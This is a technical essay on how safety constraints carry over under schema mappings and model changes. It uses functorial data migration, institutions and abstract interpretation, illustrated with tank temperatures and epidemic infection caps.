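Goguen and Burstall show that the condition holds for many-sorted first-order logic and equational logic, among others, and warn that proving it can take some work. Their basic examples replace one symbol with another, while a schema mapping can replace a column with a whole path or expression. Schultz, Spivak and Wisnesky (2023) report in *Algebraic Model Management* that many mappings used in practice need to do this. The argument above still holds for such mappings because it depends only on the values of expressions.

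The same survey contrasts two general definitions of a schema mapping. Melnik's allows any binary relation between the instances of two schemas, which fits the view of rules as sets of states. Alagić and Bernstein (2001), and later Goguen, defined a mapping as a morphism in a category of schemas, following the theory of institutions. Spivak and Wisnesky credit Bernstein and Alagić with identifying Delta as the crucial operation for carrying data backwards. *Institutions: integrating objects, XML and databases* (Alagić, 2002) proposed institutions as a common framework for several kinds of data model with integrity constraints.

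Institutions also provide a way to prove that old rules will hold without checking any data. Goguen and Burstall define a theory as a signature with a set of sentences that contains all its consequences. A theory morphism is a change of vocabulary that translates every sentence of one theory into a sentence of the other. They prove that only the first theory's axioms need checking, not all their consequences. Suppose S has twelve safety rules. If the translation of each one follows from the rules of T, then Δ(J) obeys all twelve for every valid T-instance J.

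Translation also preserves logical consequence, so if the rules on S imply e, then the translated rules imply F(e). The converse can fail because translation may make different rules identical. For example, "there is an entry in Core" and "there is an entry in Wall" are independent statements about the logs, but F turns both into "there is a tank". One of Goguen and Burstall's propositions implies that no such new implications appear if every S-instance is Δ(J) for some J. The logs don't meet this condition because Δ never produces a Core log with entries alongside an empty Wall log.

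This method works only when the rule starts on S and the data starts on T. If T has a pressure limit but F maps nothing in S to the `pressure` column, S may have no sentence that corresponds to the limit. When Sigma or Pi moves data from S to T, the satisfaction condition alone does not determine which rules hold in the result.

### Rules as patterns in the data

An embedded dependency requires a pattern R wherever a pattern W occurs. *Database queries and constraints via lifting problems* represents both patterns as categories, linked by functors W → R → S, where S is the schema. It also turns an instance I into a category with an object for every row and an arrow for every cell. For example, the `overflow` cell of tank t1 becomes an arrow from t1 to t2. A functor from this category to S sends every row to its table. An occurrence of W in I is a functor from W to the category of rows that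 sends each object of W to a row in the right table. Spivak calls an extension of this functor to R a lift.

If W is empty and R is a single alarm, the constraint requires the Alarm table to have at least one row. If W has two alarms that guard one tank and R has only one, the constraint requires any two alarms that guard the same tank to be the same alarm. Spivak also shows how to express that a relation is transitive, that one table is the product of two others, and that a column such as `overflow` has no loops through more than one row. Carcacía-Campos (2026) uses the same construction in *Directed Homotopy, Sectional Invariants, and Functorial Databases* to study choices of one record from every table that agree along all the columns. Such a choice is a lift with W empty and R equal to the whole schema. When none exists, he measures the failure by the smallest number of parts that together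 cover the schema and each allow such a choice.

The functors act on instances, so they cannot yet act on W and R, which are categories. Spivak supplies the missing step by taking the instance on W that has one row in every table and applying Sigma to it along the functor from W to S. The result is an S-instance A, and the occurrences of W in I correspond one-to-one to the maps from A to I. A contains the rows of the pattern and whatever the schema requires those rows to have. For a pattern of a single tank in the old plant schema, A has the tank, its unknown temperature, its site, its overflow tank, the overflow tank of that tank, and so on.

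In the same way, R gives an instance B, and the constraint becomes a map m: A → B. An instance I satisfies m if for every map a: A → I there is a map b: B → I with b ∘ m = a. I satisfies a denial constraint if there is no map from A to I. With a type side, A can also include a condition such as `(t.temp > 80) = true`, so that the maps from A to I pick out the tanks that are too hot.

The adjunctions now give transfer rules. Let m: A → B be a constraint on S, and let J be a T-instance. Because Sigma is left adjoint to Delta, each map a: A → Δ(J) has a partner â: Σ(A) → J, which Schultz and colleagues call its mate, and each map b: B → Δ(J) has a mate b̂: Σ(B) → J. The correspondence is natural, so b ∘ m = a exactly when b̂ ∘ Σ(m) = â. Every a therefore extends along m exactly when every â extends along Σ(m). In other words,

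Δ(J) satisfies m exactly when J satisfies Σ(m).

This agrees with the satisfaction condition. Applying Σ along W → S and then along F gives the same result as applying it once along the composite W → S → T. So Σ(m) is the old constraint with its tables and columns renamed by F.

The same argument with the other adjunction gives a rule for Pi. Let n: C → D be a constraint on T, and let I be an S-instance. Maps from C to Π(I) correspond to maps from Δ(C) to I, and likewise for D, so

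Π(I) satisfies n exactly when I satisfies Δ(n).

This lets us test a rule on the result of a join without computing the join. For example, one rule on T is that no tank has a `coreTemp` above 80. Its forbidden pattern C is one tank with a name, a core temperature above 80 and an unknown wall temperature. Delta copies this row into both logs, so Δ(C) has a Core entry above 80 and a Wall entry with the same name. The rule therefore holds in Π(I) exactly when no Core entry above 80 in I has a Wall entry with the same name. Entry c2 has no matching Wall entry, so the rule holds.

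### Why Sigma has no exact test

A similar rule for Sigma would need a description of the maps from a pattern C into Σ(I), but the adjunction describes only the maps out of Σ(I). If Sigma had a left adjoint, one could apply it to the constraint, as one does with Delta for Pi. However, Lawvere points out that a functor with a left adjoint must preserve limits, including products, and Sigma generally does not.

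The two logs are enough to show that no other choice of pattern constraints on S can fill the gap. Ignoring the columns, suppose the rule on T is that there is at least one tank. Let I₁ have one Core entry and no Wall entries, and let I₂ have one Wall entry and no Core entries. Both Σ(I₁) and Σ(I₂) contain a tank. Each row of a table in the product I₁ × I₂ pairs a row of that table in I₁ with one in I₂. Since each log is empty in one of the two instances, both logs are empty in the product, and Σ(I₁ × I₂) has no tanks.

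However, if two instances satisfy a pattern constraint, so does their product, because a map from A to I₁ × I₂ is a pair of maps and one can extend each separately. If some set of pattern constraints on S were equivalent to "Sigma produces a tank", I₁ and I₂ would satisfy it, and so would their product. The correct condition on the logs is "there is a Core entry or a Wall entry", which pattern constraints cannot express because of the "or".

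Allowing all first-order sentences would solve this case but not the general one. In Fong and Spivak's email example, Sigma produces one row for each group of people linked by chains of emails. The rule "the target table has at most one row" then holds exactly when a chain of emails links every two people. No first-order sentence about emails can express this, because each sentence can describe chains only up to a fixed length, and the chains may be longer. Logicians have long known that graph connectedness has no first-order definition.

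Some mappings do allow an exact test. Schultz and colleagues note that if F has a right adjoint G, from T to S, there is a canonical map from Σ(I) to Delta along G applied to I. When all the value types are ordinary tables, this map is an isomorphism, since both functors are left adjoint to Delta along F and left adjoints are unique. Sigma along F is then Delta along G, so the satisfaction condition applies to it. For example, suppose S has only the tables Alarm and Tank, linked by the column `guards` from Alarm to Tank, and F sends both to the single table of T. Sigma merges every alarm with the tank it guards, leaving one row per tank, so a rule holds for the merged table exactly when the same rule holds for Tank.

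### Which rules survive a migration

When no exact test is available, a one-way guarantee can still be useful. If a rule on S holds in I, we would like to know whether its translation holds in Σ(I) or Π(I).

Sigma preserves statements that some rows match a pattern, which are called positive existence statements. If a pattern A occurs in I, there is a map A → I. Composing it with the unit η: I → Δ(Σ(I)) gives a map A → Δ(Σ(I)), so A also occurs in Δ(Σ(I)). By the satisfaction condition, the translated pattern occurs in Σ(I). Sigma also preserves statements that combine patterns with "and" and "or".

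The functor Π preserves denial constraints. Suppose A does not occur in I, but its translation Σ(A) does occur in Π(I). The map Σ(A) → Π(I) has a mate A → Δ(Π(I)), and composing this mate with the counit κ: Δ(Π(I)) → I gives a map A → I, which contradicts the assumption.

A violation of a denial constraint is an occurrence of a forbidden pattern, so the two results have opposite uses in checking. Sigma preserves every violation but can create false ones. For example, an email log might have a rule that no email's sender is also its recipient. If Sigma moves all the data to a single table with no columns, the translated rule is that no row equals itself, so even an ordinary email between two people violates it. Pi never creates a violation of a rule translated from S, but it can remove one, as it does with the hot core of tank B.

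The guarantee for Pi has two limits. One is that it covers only rules translated from S. The rule that no core may be more than 20 degrees hotter than its wall is not such a translation, because it compares two columns of one tank and no single log entry has both. Pi could therefore break this rule for the two tanks named A. The exact test detects this by checking the logs for a core entry more than 20 degrees hotter than a wall entry under the same name.

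The proof also doesn't cover patterns that require two rows to be different, because the counit κ can send two different rows to the same row. Suppose no two Core entries have the same name, but the Wall log has two entries for tank A. Pi joins the single Core entry to both, so the result has two different tanks with the same name.

Implications can fail under either functor. Suppose each log also has a table of inspectors' sign-offs, and F sends both tables to one table of sign-offs for tanks. If every Core entry has a sign-off but no Wall entry does, the translated rule is that every tank has a sign-off, and it fails under Sigma because the rows from Wall have none. Suppose instead that every entry in both logs has a sign-off, but different inspectors signed for the core and the wall of tank A. A sign-off in the new table has only one inspector, so Pi cannot join the two. Tank A then has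 no sign-off in Π(I), although both of its log entries had one.

Σ and Π both preserve every rule when F is full and faithful, meaning that for any two tables s and s′ of S, F matches the paths from s to s′ one-to-one with the paths from F(s) to F(s′). In the formula for Σ at the table F(s′), every path from some F(s) then comes from a unique path in S. All the rows therefore merge into the existing rows of s′, so Δ(Σ(I)) is isomorphic to I. A similar argument with limits shows that Δ(Π(I)) is also isomorphic to I. By the satisfaction condition, a first-order sentence on S holds in I exactly when its translation holds in Σ(I), and likewise for Π(I).

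An upgrade that only adds a Valve table, with a foreign key to Tank, is of this kind. Sigma leaves the new table empty and Pi adds one valve for each tank, but both leave the old tables unchanged. The mapping from the logs is not full. It sends Core and Wall to the same table in T, so the trivial path connects their images, but S has no path from Core to Wall.

The table below summarises what happens to a rule written on S. "Exact" means the rule and its translation always have the same truth value, "kept" means a rule that holds before the migration also holds after it, and "can fail" means it may not hold afterwards.

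| Form of the rule | Delta, from J to Δ(J) | Sigma, from I to Σ(I) | Pi, from I to Π(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rows match a pattern | exact | kept | can fail |
| No rows match a pattern (without "different rows") | exact | can fail | kept |
| Every match of one pattern extends to another | exact | can fail | can fail |
| Any first-order sentence, if F is full and faithful | exact | exact | exact |
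| Basis | the satisfaction condition of Goguen and Burstall | derived above from the unit η, with counterexamples | derived above from the counit κ, with counterexamples |

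## What happens to a safety predicate when a variable is split?

Splitting a variable does less damage to a safety rule than any other change to a model. If engineers can compute the old variable from the new ones, they can replace it with that calculation throughout the rule. By the satisfaction condition, the new rule then holds exactly when the old one does. In the tank model, a mapping F from the old schema S to the new schema T sends `temp` to some expression e in `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`. The rule "no tank has a `temp` above 80" becomes "no tank has a value of e above 80".

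A safety predicate is easy to transfer when a variable is split, because the coarse-graining map runs from the new states to the old ones. We take the predicate's preimage under this map, so a new state satisfies the predicate exactly when the corresponding old state does, and we don't have to choose between the existential and universal images.

Schultz and Wisnesky define the translation of an expression by translating its innermost part first. In `t.overflow.temp`, the temperature of a tank's overflow tank, the mapping leaves `t.overflow` unchanged and substitutes it into e, the expression that replaces `temp`. If e is the maximum of the core and wall temperatures, the result is `max(t.overflow.coreTemp, t.overflow.wallTemp)`. *Algebraic Databases* includes a mapping of this kind, which sends a single column, `diff`, to the salary of a department's secretary minus that of an employee.

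The method fails if the new columns do not determine the old variable. Suppose `temp` was an average that depended on how full the tank was. If T does not record the fill level, no expression in T gives the old value.

### Mean or maximum

If a tank's core is at 70 °C and its wall is at 88 °C, whether it meets the old limit of 80 °C depends on the expression that replaces `temp`.

| `temp` becomes | Translated rule | Value for the tank at (70, 88) | Result |
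|---|---|---|---|
| `coreTemp` | the core is at most 80 | 70 | passes |
| `wallTemp` | the wall is at most 80 | 88 | fails |
| the mean | the two temperatures add up to at most 160 | 79 | passes |
| the maximum | both temperatures are at most 80 | 88 | fails |
| the minimum | at least one temperature is at most 80 | 70 | passes |

All five mappings are formally valid. A mapping has to preserve the old schema's equations, but the only equation, `overflow.site = site`, does not involve `temp`, so it doesn't restrict e. Even setting e to the constant 20 would be valid, and every tank would then pass.

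The right choice depends on the reason for the limit. If the plant set the limit to stop the liquid from overflowing as it warms and expands, the mean may be a good measure of the danger. If the liquid decomposes wherever it is hotter than 80 °C, the engineer needs the maximum. The schema doesn't record this reason, so the functor carries whichever rule the engineer's choice of e implies.

Engineers may know only that the old reading lay between the core and wall temperatures. The maximum of the two is then the cautious choice for an upper limit, because if it is at most 80, so is every value in between. For a lower limit, such as "at least 5" to prevent freezing, the cautious choice is the minimum. But a mapping has only one expression for `temp` and uses it in every rule. If that expression is the maximum, a tank with its core at 40 °C and its wall at 2 °C passes the rule against freezing.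 Being cautious in both directions requires a separate mapping for each rule.

Writing the limit into the old schema makes the validity check stricter. If S contains the equation `(t.temp > 80) = false`, then `(e > 80) = false` must be provable in T. A new schema with no temperature limits fails this test for all five expressions in the table. If T limits the mean to 80, the mapping to the maximum is invalid, because the tank at (70, 88) satisfies T's limit but violates the translated equation. If T limits the maximum to 80, the mappings to the mean and the maximum are both valid, provided the type side has enough arithmetic to prove that a mean never exceeds a maximum. The check can therefore detect a new schema whose limits are too weak, but only for the e that the engineer has chosen. Schultz and Wisnesky point out that the check is semi-decidable, which means that a program can eventually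 confirm any valid mapping but may run forever on an invalid one.

The code behind a function can also change the rule. In CQL, the software for functorial migration, a mapping sends each column to a small function of a row, as Schultz and colleagues show. An entry for the tanks could be `temp -> lambda t:Tank. mean(coreTemp(t), wallTemp(t))`, with `mean` declared in the type side. The *CQL Tutorial* declares addition there with a line of JavaScript that converts the result to a whole number. A `mean` written the same way would drop the fraction, so a tank with readings of 80 and 81 °C would have a mean of 80 instead of 80.5, and would pass.

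### One tank, many cells

A more detailed model might divide each tank into cells, with more cells in the larger tanks. The new schema has a table Cell, with a column `tank` that points to the cell's tank and a column `cellTemp`. A mapping must send `temp` to an expression that starts from a row of Tank. No column leads from Tank to Cell, so no such expression can reach the cells.

An engineer can work around this for the maximum by writing "no cell is above 80" by hand, an ordinary denial constraint equivalent to limiting each tank's maximum. A mapping that sends the old Tank table to Cell would produce the same rule, but the mapping would also need a column from each cell to an overflow cell and one from each alarm to a cell, and T has neither.

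Another option is to add a column `hottest` from Tank to Cell, with two equations:

- `t.hottest.tank = t` for every tank t;
- `(c.cellTemp > c.tank.hottest.cellTemp) = false` for every cell c.

Each equation concerns a single row, so Schultz and Wisnesky's restrictions allow both. Together, the equations force `hottest` to point to a cell with the highest temperature in its tank. The mapping can then send `temp` to `hottest.cellTemp`, and the rule carries over exactly. Somebody still has to find the hottest cell to fill in `hottest`, and every tank must have at least one cell. The method doesn't extend to a sum or a mean, because there may be no cell with that temperature.

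Delta, Sigma and Pi cannot compute these quantities either, because they and their combinations are functors, and no functor from T-instances to S-instances can give each tank the mean temperature of its cells. Suppose a plant has one tank with one cell at 84 °C, and the tank gains a second cell at 72 °C. The old instance maps to the enlarged one, so the functor would have to produce a map from a tank with `temp` 84 to a tank with `temp` 78. No such map exists, because maps between instances respect columns and leave the numbers fixed. The same argument rules out the sum, which rises to 156, and the maximum, which changes if the new cell is at 90 °C.

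Spivak (2021), in *Functorial aggregation*, identifies this as one reason why category theorists had no adequate account of totals and averages, even though databases compute them all the time. He starts with two functions, π from a set E to a set D and s from E to a set of values M. For the tanks, E is the set of cells, D is the set of tanks, π is `tank` and s is `cellTemp`. The aggregate at d combines the values over the fibre of d:

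agg(d) = s(e₁) ⊛ s(e₂) ⊛ … ⊛ s(eₙ), where e₁, …, eₙ are the elements of E that π sends to d.

Each fibre must be finite, and ⊛ must make M a commutative monoid. This means that the order and grouping of the values do not matter, and that ⊛ has a neutral element, which is the result for an empty fibre. Addition qualifies, with 0 as its neutral element, and so does the maximum if M includes −∞. A tank with no recorded cells would therefore pass any upper limit of zero or more, so the new schema must also require every tank to have at least one cell.

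Spivak's main theorem is that every finite instance has an aggregate along every path of foreign keys, and that aggregating in stages gives the same result as aggregating all at once. In his example, employees belong to departments and departments to colleges. Adding the salaries in each department and then adding a college's department totals gives the same figure as adding the salaries of everyone in the college. He derives this within a theory of polynomial functors that also describes queries.

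The theorem concerns one instance at a time and does not make aggregation a functor from instances to instances, so it provides no adjunction for testing patterns, as Delta does for the results of Pi. However, translating the rule exactly requires only the values. If engineers replace `temp` with the aggregate over a tank's cells, the new rule holds exactly when the aggregated data obeys the old one. The new rule is difficult to write down because a first-order sentence contains a fixed number of additions, while the number of cells can vary. A rule about a sum or a mean therefore requires a language with aggregation. *Representing Knowledge and Querying Data using Double-Functorial Semantics* (2024), which takes a different categorical approach to databases, leaves open whether its queries can include aggregation.

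The mean needs extra care because it does not form a monoid. Suppose a site has one tank with three cells at 76 °C and another with a single cell at 60 °C. The old rule requires the average over the site's tanks to stay below 70 °C. The tank means are 76 and 60, which average 68, so the site passes. The average over all four cells is 72, so averaging the cells directly gives a different rule, which the site fails. Totals and counts do add up correctly in stages, so a database can store both and divide at the end. Here that gives 72, the average over cells, so the engineers still have to decide which average the rule refers to.

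### A cap on infections

Epidemiologists often split the variables of their models. The basic SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and has two processes, infection and recovery. Suppose a health authority requires that no more than 1,000 people be infected at once, and the modellers then divide the population by age.

*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling* (Libkind, Baas and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of split. It represents a model as a Petri net, a diagram of places (here, groups of people) and transitions that move people between them. A second net has a place for each age group, Child and Adult. Both nets map to a small third net that classifies the transitions as contacts between two people, changes in disease status or changes of group. The split model consists of all pairs of items, one from each of the first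 two nets, that map to the same item in the third. Category theorists call this construction a pullback.

Splitting the SIR model by the two age groups produces six places, such as (infected, child), and five transitions. Two of the transitions are recoveries, one for each age group. The other three are infections from child to child, from adult to adult, and from child to adult. The age net does not allow adults to infect children.

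The pullback comes with a projection back to the original model, which sends both (infected, child) and (infected, adult) to "infected". If a state records the number of people in each place, the coarse-graining map adds up the numbers in each fibre. The exact translation of the cap is therefore

infected children + infected adults ≤ 1,000.

Copying the cap to each group would allow up to 2,000 infections. For example, 900 infected children and 800 infected adults would both be within their limits, but the total would be 1,700. The error grows with the number of groups, so a copied cap would allow 20,000 infections in the SIR model with 20 age groups described in *From Epidemic to Pandemic Modelling* (2021). The paper warns that building such models by hand is error-prone, and recommends a kind of Petri net that stores the repeated pattern only once. Unlike a cap that names each group, a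 cap on the sum over the fibre would not have to change when the model goes from two groups to 20, because the sum is Spivak's aggregate with the new places as E, the old places as D and the number of people as s.

Dividing a cap of 1,000 infected people into limits of 500 adults and 500 children is safe but too strict. It keeps the total within 1,000, but it rejects 700 infected adults and 100 infected children, even though the total is only 800.

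Copying an upper limit to every part of a split variable limits the maximum of the parts. For temperatures, this is stricter than limiting the mean, because the maximum is at least as high as the mean. For numbers of people, it is laxer than limiting the sum, since the total can exceed the limit even when no single part does. Physicists call a quantity like temperature intensive and one that adds up across the parts of a system extensive, but a schema that stores both as Number does not record the difference.

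Some properties survive the split automatically. Libkind and colleagues point out that every transition in their third net has as many inputs as outputs, so any model with a map to that net keeps its total population constant. The split model has such a map, so it keeps this property. The cap does not carry over in this way because it concerns the number of people in a place, which the structure of the net does not determine. Libkind and colleagues leave checking models against contracts to future work. Whether the two infected groups together grow and shrink as the single group did is a separate question about the models' dynamics.

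### Hazards that the old variable could not show

An exact translation of a rule is a preimage, so it accepts or rejects each fibre as a whole and cannot separate states that had the same value of the old variable. If `temp` becomes the maximum of the core and wall temperatures, a tank at (80, 75) and a tank at (80, 20) are in the same fibre, and both pass. But the second tank's core is 60 degrees hotter than its wall, which could crack the shell. The plant's rule that no core may be more than 20 degrees hotter than its wall accepts the first tank and rejects the second, so it cannot be the translation of any rule about `temp`.

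The infection cap has the same limitation. It accepts 1,000 infected children and no infected adults, even if the region's hospitals can treat only 300 children.

The universal image shows how strict the old model's limit on `temp` would have had to be to prevent cracks. Suppose nothing in the tanks is ever colder than 10 °C. If the higher of a tank's two temperatures is y, the worst case is a core at y and a wall at 10 °C, which obeys the 20-degree rule only if y is at most 30 °C. So the old model could have prevented cracks only with a limit of 30 °C instead of 80 °C. If the wall could be arbitrarily cold, no limit on `temp` would have been low enough.

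The engineers therefore have to add a rule about the difference themselves. Doing so cannot weaken the old guarantee, because any state that obeys both rules obeys the translated one. They can look for other missing rules by checking whether states in the same fibre are equally safe. For example, the fibre over 80 includes tanks at (80, 10) and (10, 80). The 20-degree rule excludes the first but accepts the second, where the wall is 70 degrees hotter than the core.

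## What happens when variables are merged?

Merging variables makes a safety rule harder to translate than splitting one does, because the coarse-graining map now runs from the old states to the new ones. Each new state describes many old ones, and some of them may obey the rule while others break it. For most merges, the rule therefore has no exact translation, only one bound that is too lax and another that is too strict.

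Suppose a tank has a core temperature x and a wall temperature y, both between 0 and 100 °C, and the rule is that neither exceeds 80. The next version of the model keeps only their mean, z = (x + y)/2.

### The mean of two temperatures

The fibre of z consists of all the pairs (x, y) in range with x + y = 2z. The existential image of the rule contains each z whose fibre has at least one safe pair. If z is at most 80, the pair (z, z) is safe. If z is above 80, at least one of the temperatures is too, because a mean never exceeds the larger of its two numbers. The existential image is therefore

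z ≤ 80.

This limit admits a tank at (100, 60), whose core is 20 degrees too hot.

The universal image contains each z whose fibre has only safe pairs, so it depends on the hottest temperature that a given mean allows. When z is at most 50, one temperature can be as high as 2z, with the other at 0. When z is above 50, one of them can be 100. All the pairs are safe exactly when 2z ≤ 80, so the universal image is

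z ≤ 40.

This limit is sound, but it rejects a tank at (70, 70), which is well within the old rule. The fibre over a mean of 70 contains both (70, 70) and the unsafe pair (100, 40). Every mean above 40 and up to 80 likewise has both safe and unsafe pairs in its fibre.

The areas of these regions show roughly how much each limit misclassifies. The safe pairs fill a square of area 80 × 80 = 6,400, and the strict limit rejects the half of it where the mean is above 40. The unsafe pairs have an area of 3,600. The lax limit rejects only the 800 where the mean is above 80, so it accepts 78% of the unsafe pairs.

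For safety, the engineers need the strict one. They can find it by carrying the safe set forward with the universal image, or by carrying the unsafe set forward with the existential image and forbidding the result. Unsafe tanks have means ranging from just above 40, when one temperature is just above 80 and the other is 0, up to 100. Forbidding these values leaves z ≤ 40 again.

An easy mistake is to copy the number 80 from the old rule to the new variable, which gives the existential image of the safe set. The functorial formalism doesn't prevent this. A schema mapping from the old schema to the new one can send both `coreTemp` and `wallTemp` to `temp`, which now holds the mean. The mapping translates the old rule into "no tank has a `temp` above 80", and the satisfaction condition holds. But Delta along this mapping gives every tank a core and a wall at the same temperature. A tank at (100,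 60) has a mean of 80, so Delta reconstructs it as a tank at (80, 80). The equivalence holds for that reconstructed tank but not for the real one.

The mapping in the other direction, which sends `temp` to the mean of `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`, is more useful. Delta along it computes the merge, and the satisfaction condition translates any rule about z exactly into a rule about x and y. Engineers can use this to check a proposed limit without calculating either image. For example, "z is at most 40" becomes "x + y is at most 80", which implies the old rule because neither temperature is negative. A limit of 45 fails the check because x + y ≤ 90 allows a tank at (90, 0), which breaks the old rule.

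Dropping a variable gives the same two bounds. Doherty and Szałas's *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions* (2023) describes a system that must keep either its temperature or its pressure low, and whose temperature sensor then breaks. The existential image places no constraint on the pressure, because the temperature might be low. The universal image is that the pressure is low, which is what an operator would want to know. Logicians call these the strongest necessary condition and the weakest sufficient condition. AI researchers studying how to remove a concept from a knowledge base had mostly used the existential version, and Doherty and Szałas were surprised to find no explicit treatment of the universal one. They also found that the universal version typically takes less computation.

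### When a merge is exact

Let f map detailed states to coarse states, and let A be a rule on the detailed states, treated as the set of states that satisfy it. A has an exact coarse version if there is a set B of coarse states with f⁻¹(B) = A. Such a B exists exactly when A has the same truth value for all detailed states that f merges into the same coarse state.

One direction is immediate: if B exists, then A is a preimage, and a preimage accepts or rejects each fibre as a whole.

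For the converse, suppose that A has the same truth value throughout each fibre, and let B be the existential image of A. If s is in A, then f(s) is in B by definition. If f(s) is in B, then some s′ in the fibre of f(s) is in A. Since s is in the same fibre, it is in A too. So f⁻¹(B) = A. The universal image also works, since the two images then differ only on coarse states with empty fibres.

Replacing x and y with their maximum meets this criterion. If the larger of the two temperatures is at most 80, every pair in the fibre obeys the rule, and if it is above 80, none does. Both images are therefore z ≤ 80, so the rule carries over exactly.

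A merge that meets the criterion for one rule may fail it for another. Keeping only the maximum fails for a rule against freezing, "both temperatures are at least 5", because the fibre over 50 contains both (50, 50), which satisfies the rule, and (50, 0), which breaks it. Keeping the minimum as well solves this. Doing so barely simplifies a model with two temperatures, but it would reduce a tank's ten sensor readings to two variables. The upper limit, the lower limit and the rule "no two sensors differ by more than 20 degrees" would all carry over exactly.

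Engineers who know all their rules in advance can design the merge around them. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes one such method, predicate abstraction, which starts from a list of predicates and merges only the states that agree on all of them. Each coarse state is a string of bits, one per predicate, so k predicates give 2ᵏ coarse states. The predicates "x is at most 80" and "y is at most 80" give four, and the tank rule is true in exactly one of them. Any combination of the listed predicates with "and", "or" and "not" is also exact, but a rule added later may not be. If the plant lowers its limit to 75, the coarse state in which both predicates hold contains (70, 70), which is within the new limit, and (78, 78), which isn't.

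### How known limits on the variables help

The sound limit on the mean is as low as 40 because it has to allow for tanks such as (82, 0), which may never occur. Suppose the engineers have proved that x and y never differ by more than 10 degrees. A condition that holds in every state the system can reach is called an invariant. If R is the set of states that satisfy it, the sound rule becomes

{z : every pair in the fibre of z that is also in R is in A}.

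If the mean is z, the higher temperature can now be at most z + 5, with the other at z − 5. The sound limit therefore rises from 40 to 75, and the tank at (70, 70) passes. The existential image is still z ≤ 80, so the invariant reduces the gap between the two bounds from 40 degrees to 5.

| What is known about x and y | Existential image | Universal image |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | z ≤ 80 | empty |
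| neither is below absolute zero, −273.15 °C | z ≤ 80 | z ≤ −96.6 |
| both are between 0 and 100 | z ≤ 80 | z ≤ 40 |
| both are between 0 and 100, and they differ by at most 10 | z ≤ 80 | z ≤ 75 |
| they are always equal | z ≤ 80 | z ≤ 80 |

The universal image is empty when the ranges are unbounded. For any mean z, the fibre contains the pairs (z + t, z − t), and a large enough t puts the first temperature above 80. So no value of the mean guarantees safety, and the only sound rule rejects every state.

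The lower bound on the temperatures prevents this. If neither temperature can fall below L, the hottest possible temperature is 2z − L, and the sound limit is (80 + L)/2. The limit of 40 does not depend on the upper bound of 100. Absolute zero is always a lower bound, but it gives a limit of about −97 °C, which is useless for a chemical plant.

Bounded ranges are not always enough either. Suppose both temperatures must stay between 5 and 80. The upper limit requires a mean of at most 40, as before. The lower limit requires a mean of at least 52.5, because at any lower mean one temperature could be below 5 while the other stays within its limit of 100. No mean satisfies both conditions, so the universal image is empty. With the invariant, the coldest possible temperature is z − 5, and the sound range for the mean is 10 to 75.

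Invariants become more useful as more variables merge. If ten sensors, each reading between 0 and 100 °C, are replaced by their mean, one could read 80 °C while the others read 0 °C, so the sound limit on the mean falls to 8 °C. If no two sensors ever differ by more than 10 °C, the worst case is one sensor at 80 °C and nine at 70 °C, and the sound limit is 71 °C.

The limit of 75 is sound only if the invariant holds, and the merged model can't show when it fails. If a stirrer breaks and a tank reaches (90, 56), its mean of 73 is still within the limit. The engineers can guard against this by keeping one extra variable, a flag that records whether the two temperatures are within 10 degrees of each other. The sound rule is then "at most 75 if the flag is true, and at most 40 otherwise", which rejects the tank with the broken stirrer.

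Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* gives algorithms for automatically discovering invariants of the form ±x ± y ≤ c in programs. For example, "x and y differ by at most 10" combines two such invariants, x − y ≤ 10 and y − x ≤ 10. For n variables, the method needs memory proportional to n², and each operation takes time proportional to n³. Methods that find only a range for each variable are faster but miss relations between variables, while methods that find arbitrary linear inequalities can take exponential memory in practice.

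The invariants that such tools find can depend on which other variables are present. Kincaid and Zhu (2026), in *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis*, discuss two short programs with the same loop, in which a counter rises from 1 to 5. One program also updates a second variable that has no effect on the counter. A standard analysis finds that the counter is between 1 and 5 in the simpler program, but only that it is at most 5 in the other. For the tank, losing a lower bound in this way would remove the sound limit of 40 on the mean.

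### Abstract interpretation

Computer scientists have worked with such approximations since 1977, when Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a general theory of analysing programs through simplified descriptions of their states. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) explains that the method is sound by construction, which means that if the simplified analysis finds that a program meets its specification, the program does meet it.

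The theory relates a concrete domain C, such as sets of detailed states, to an abstract domain A, such as sets of coarse states. Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025), in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, define a Galois connection between them as a pair of functions, α from C to A and γ from A to C, with

α(c) ≤ a exactly when c ≤ γ(a).

One of their examples pairs the existential image with the preimage along any function. This pair is the first of the two adjunctions between images and preimages, so the two theories share their central definition. The fibre criterion also has a counterpart, γ(α(A)) = A, which means that carrying the rule A to the coarse states and back adds no states to it. Ascari, Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Limits and Difficulties in the Design of Under-Approximation Abstract Domains*, call a set with this property representable.

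Program analysts usually speak of over-approximation as the sound choice, which may seem to contradict the advice to carry safe sets with the universal image. The difference is that they over-approximate what the system does, while the universal image under-approximates what it is allowed to do. A proof can use both. If R is the set of states the tank can reach, it is enough to show that

∃f(R) ⊆ ∀f(A),

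because R is then contained in f⁻¹(∀f(A)), and so in A. If the reachable means never exceed 38, for example, the tank is safe. If they go up to 60, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, uses false alarms to improve the merge. Their tool checks a coarse model of a hardware design, and when it finds a violation, it tests whether the detailed design can produce it. If not, the violation is a false alarm, and the tool splits the coarse state responsible and checks again. The flag for the two temperatures is a split of this sort, made by hand. The paper proves that finding the coarsest split that removes a false alarm is NP-hard, so the tool looks for a reasonably good one instead. On a Fujitsu design with about 500 latches, which two existing model checkers had failed to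 verify, the tool simplified 144 variables, needed only three rounds of refinement, and found a subtle error.

An abstraction is complete when the analysis loses no precision, which Baldan and colleagues report happens quite seldom. One can always refine an abstraction until it is complete, but this may restore the original detailed model and undo the benefit of merging. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) also treats completeness as rare in practice, and uses a weaker requirement that the loss of precision be at most some number ε.

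The universal image has attracted less attention than the existential one. Schmidt, in *Closed and logical relations for over- and under-approximation of powersets*, observes that almost all analyses based on Galois connections over-approximate, and that reusing γ for under-approximation adds the strong requirement that γ preserve joins, the least upper bounds in the abstract domain. Preimages of arbitrary sets meet this requirement because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, but many practical abstract domains don't meet it because they contain only sets of a convenient shape.

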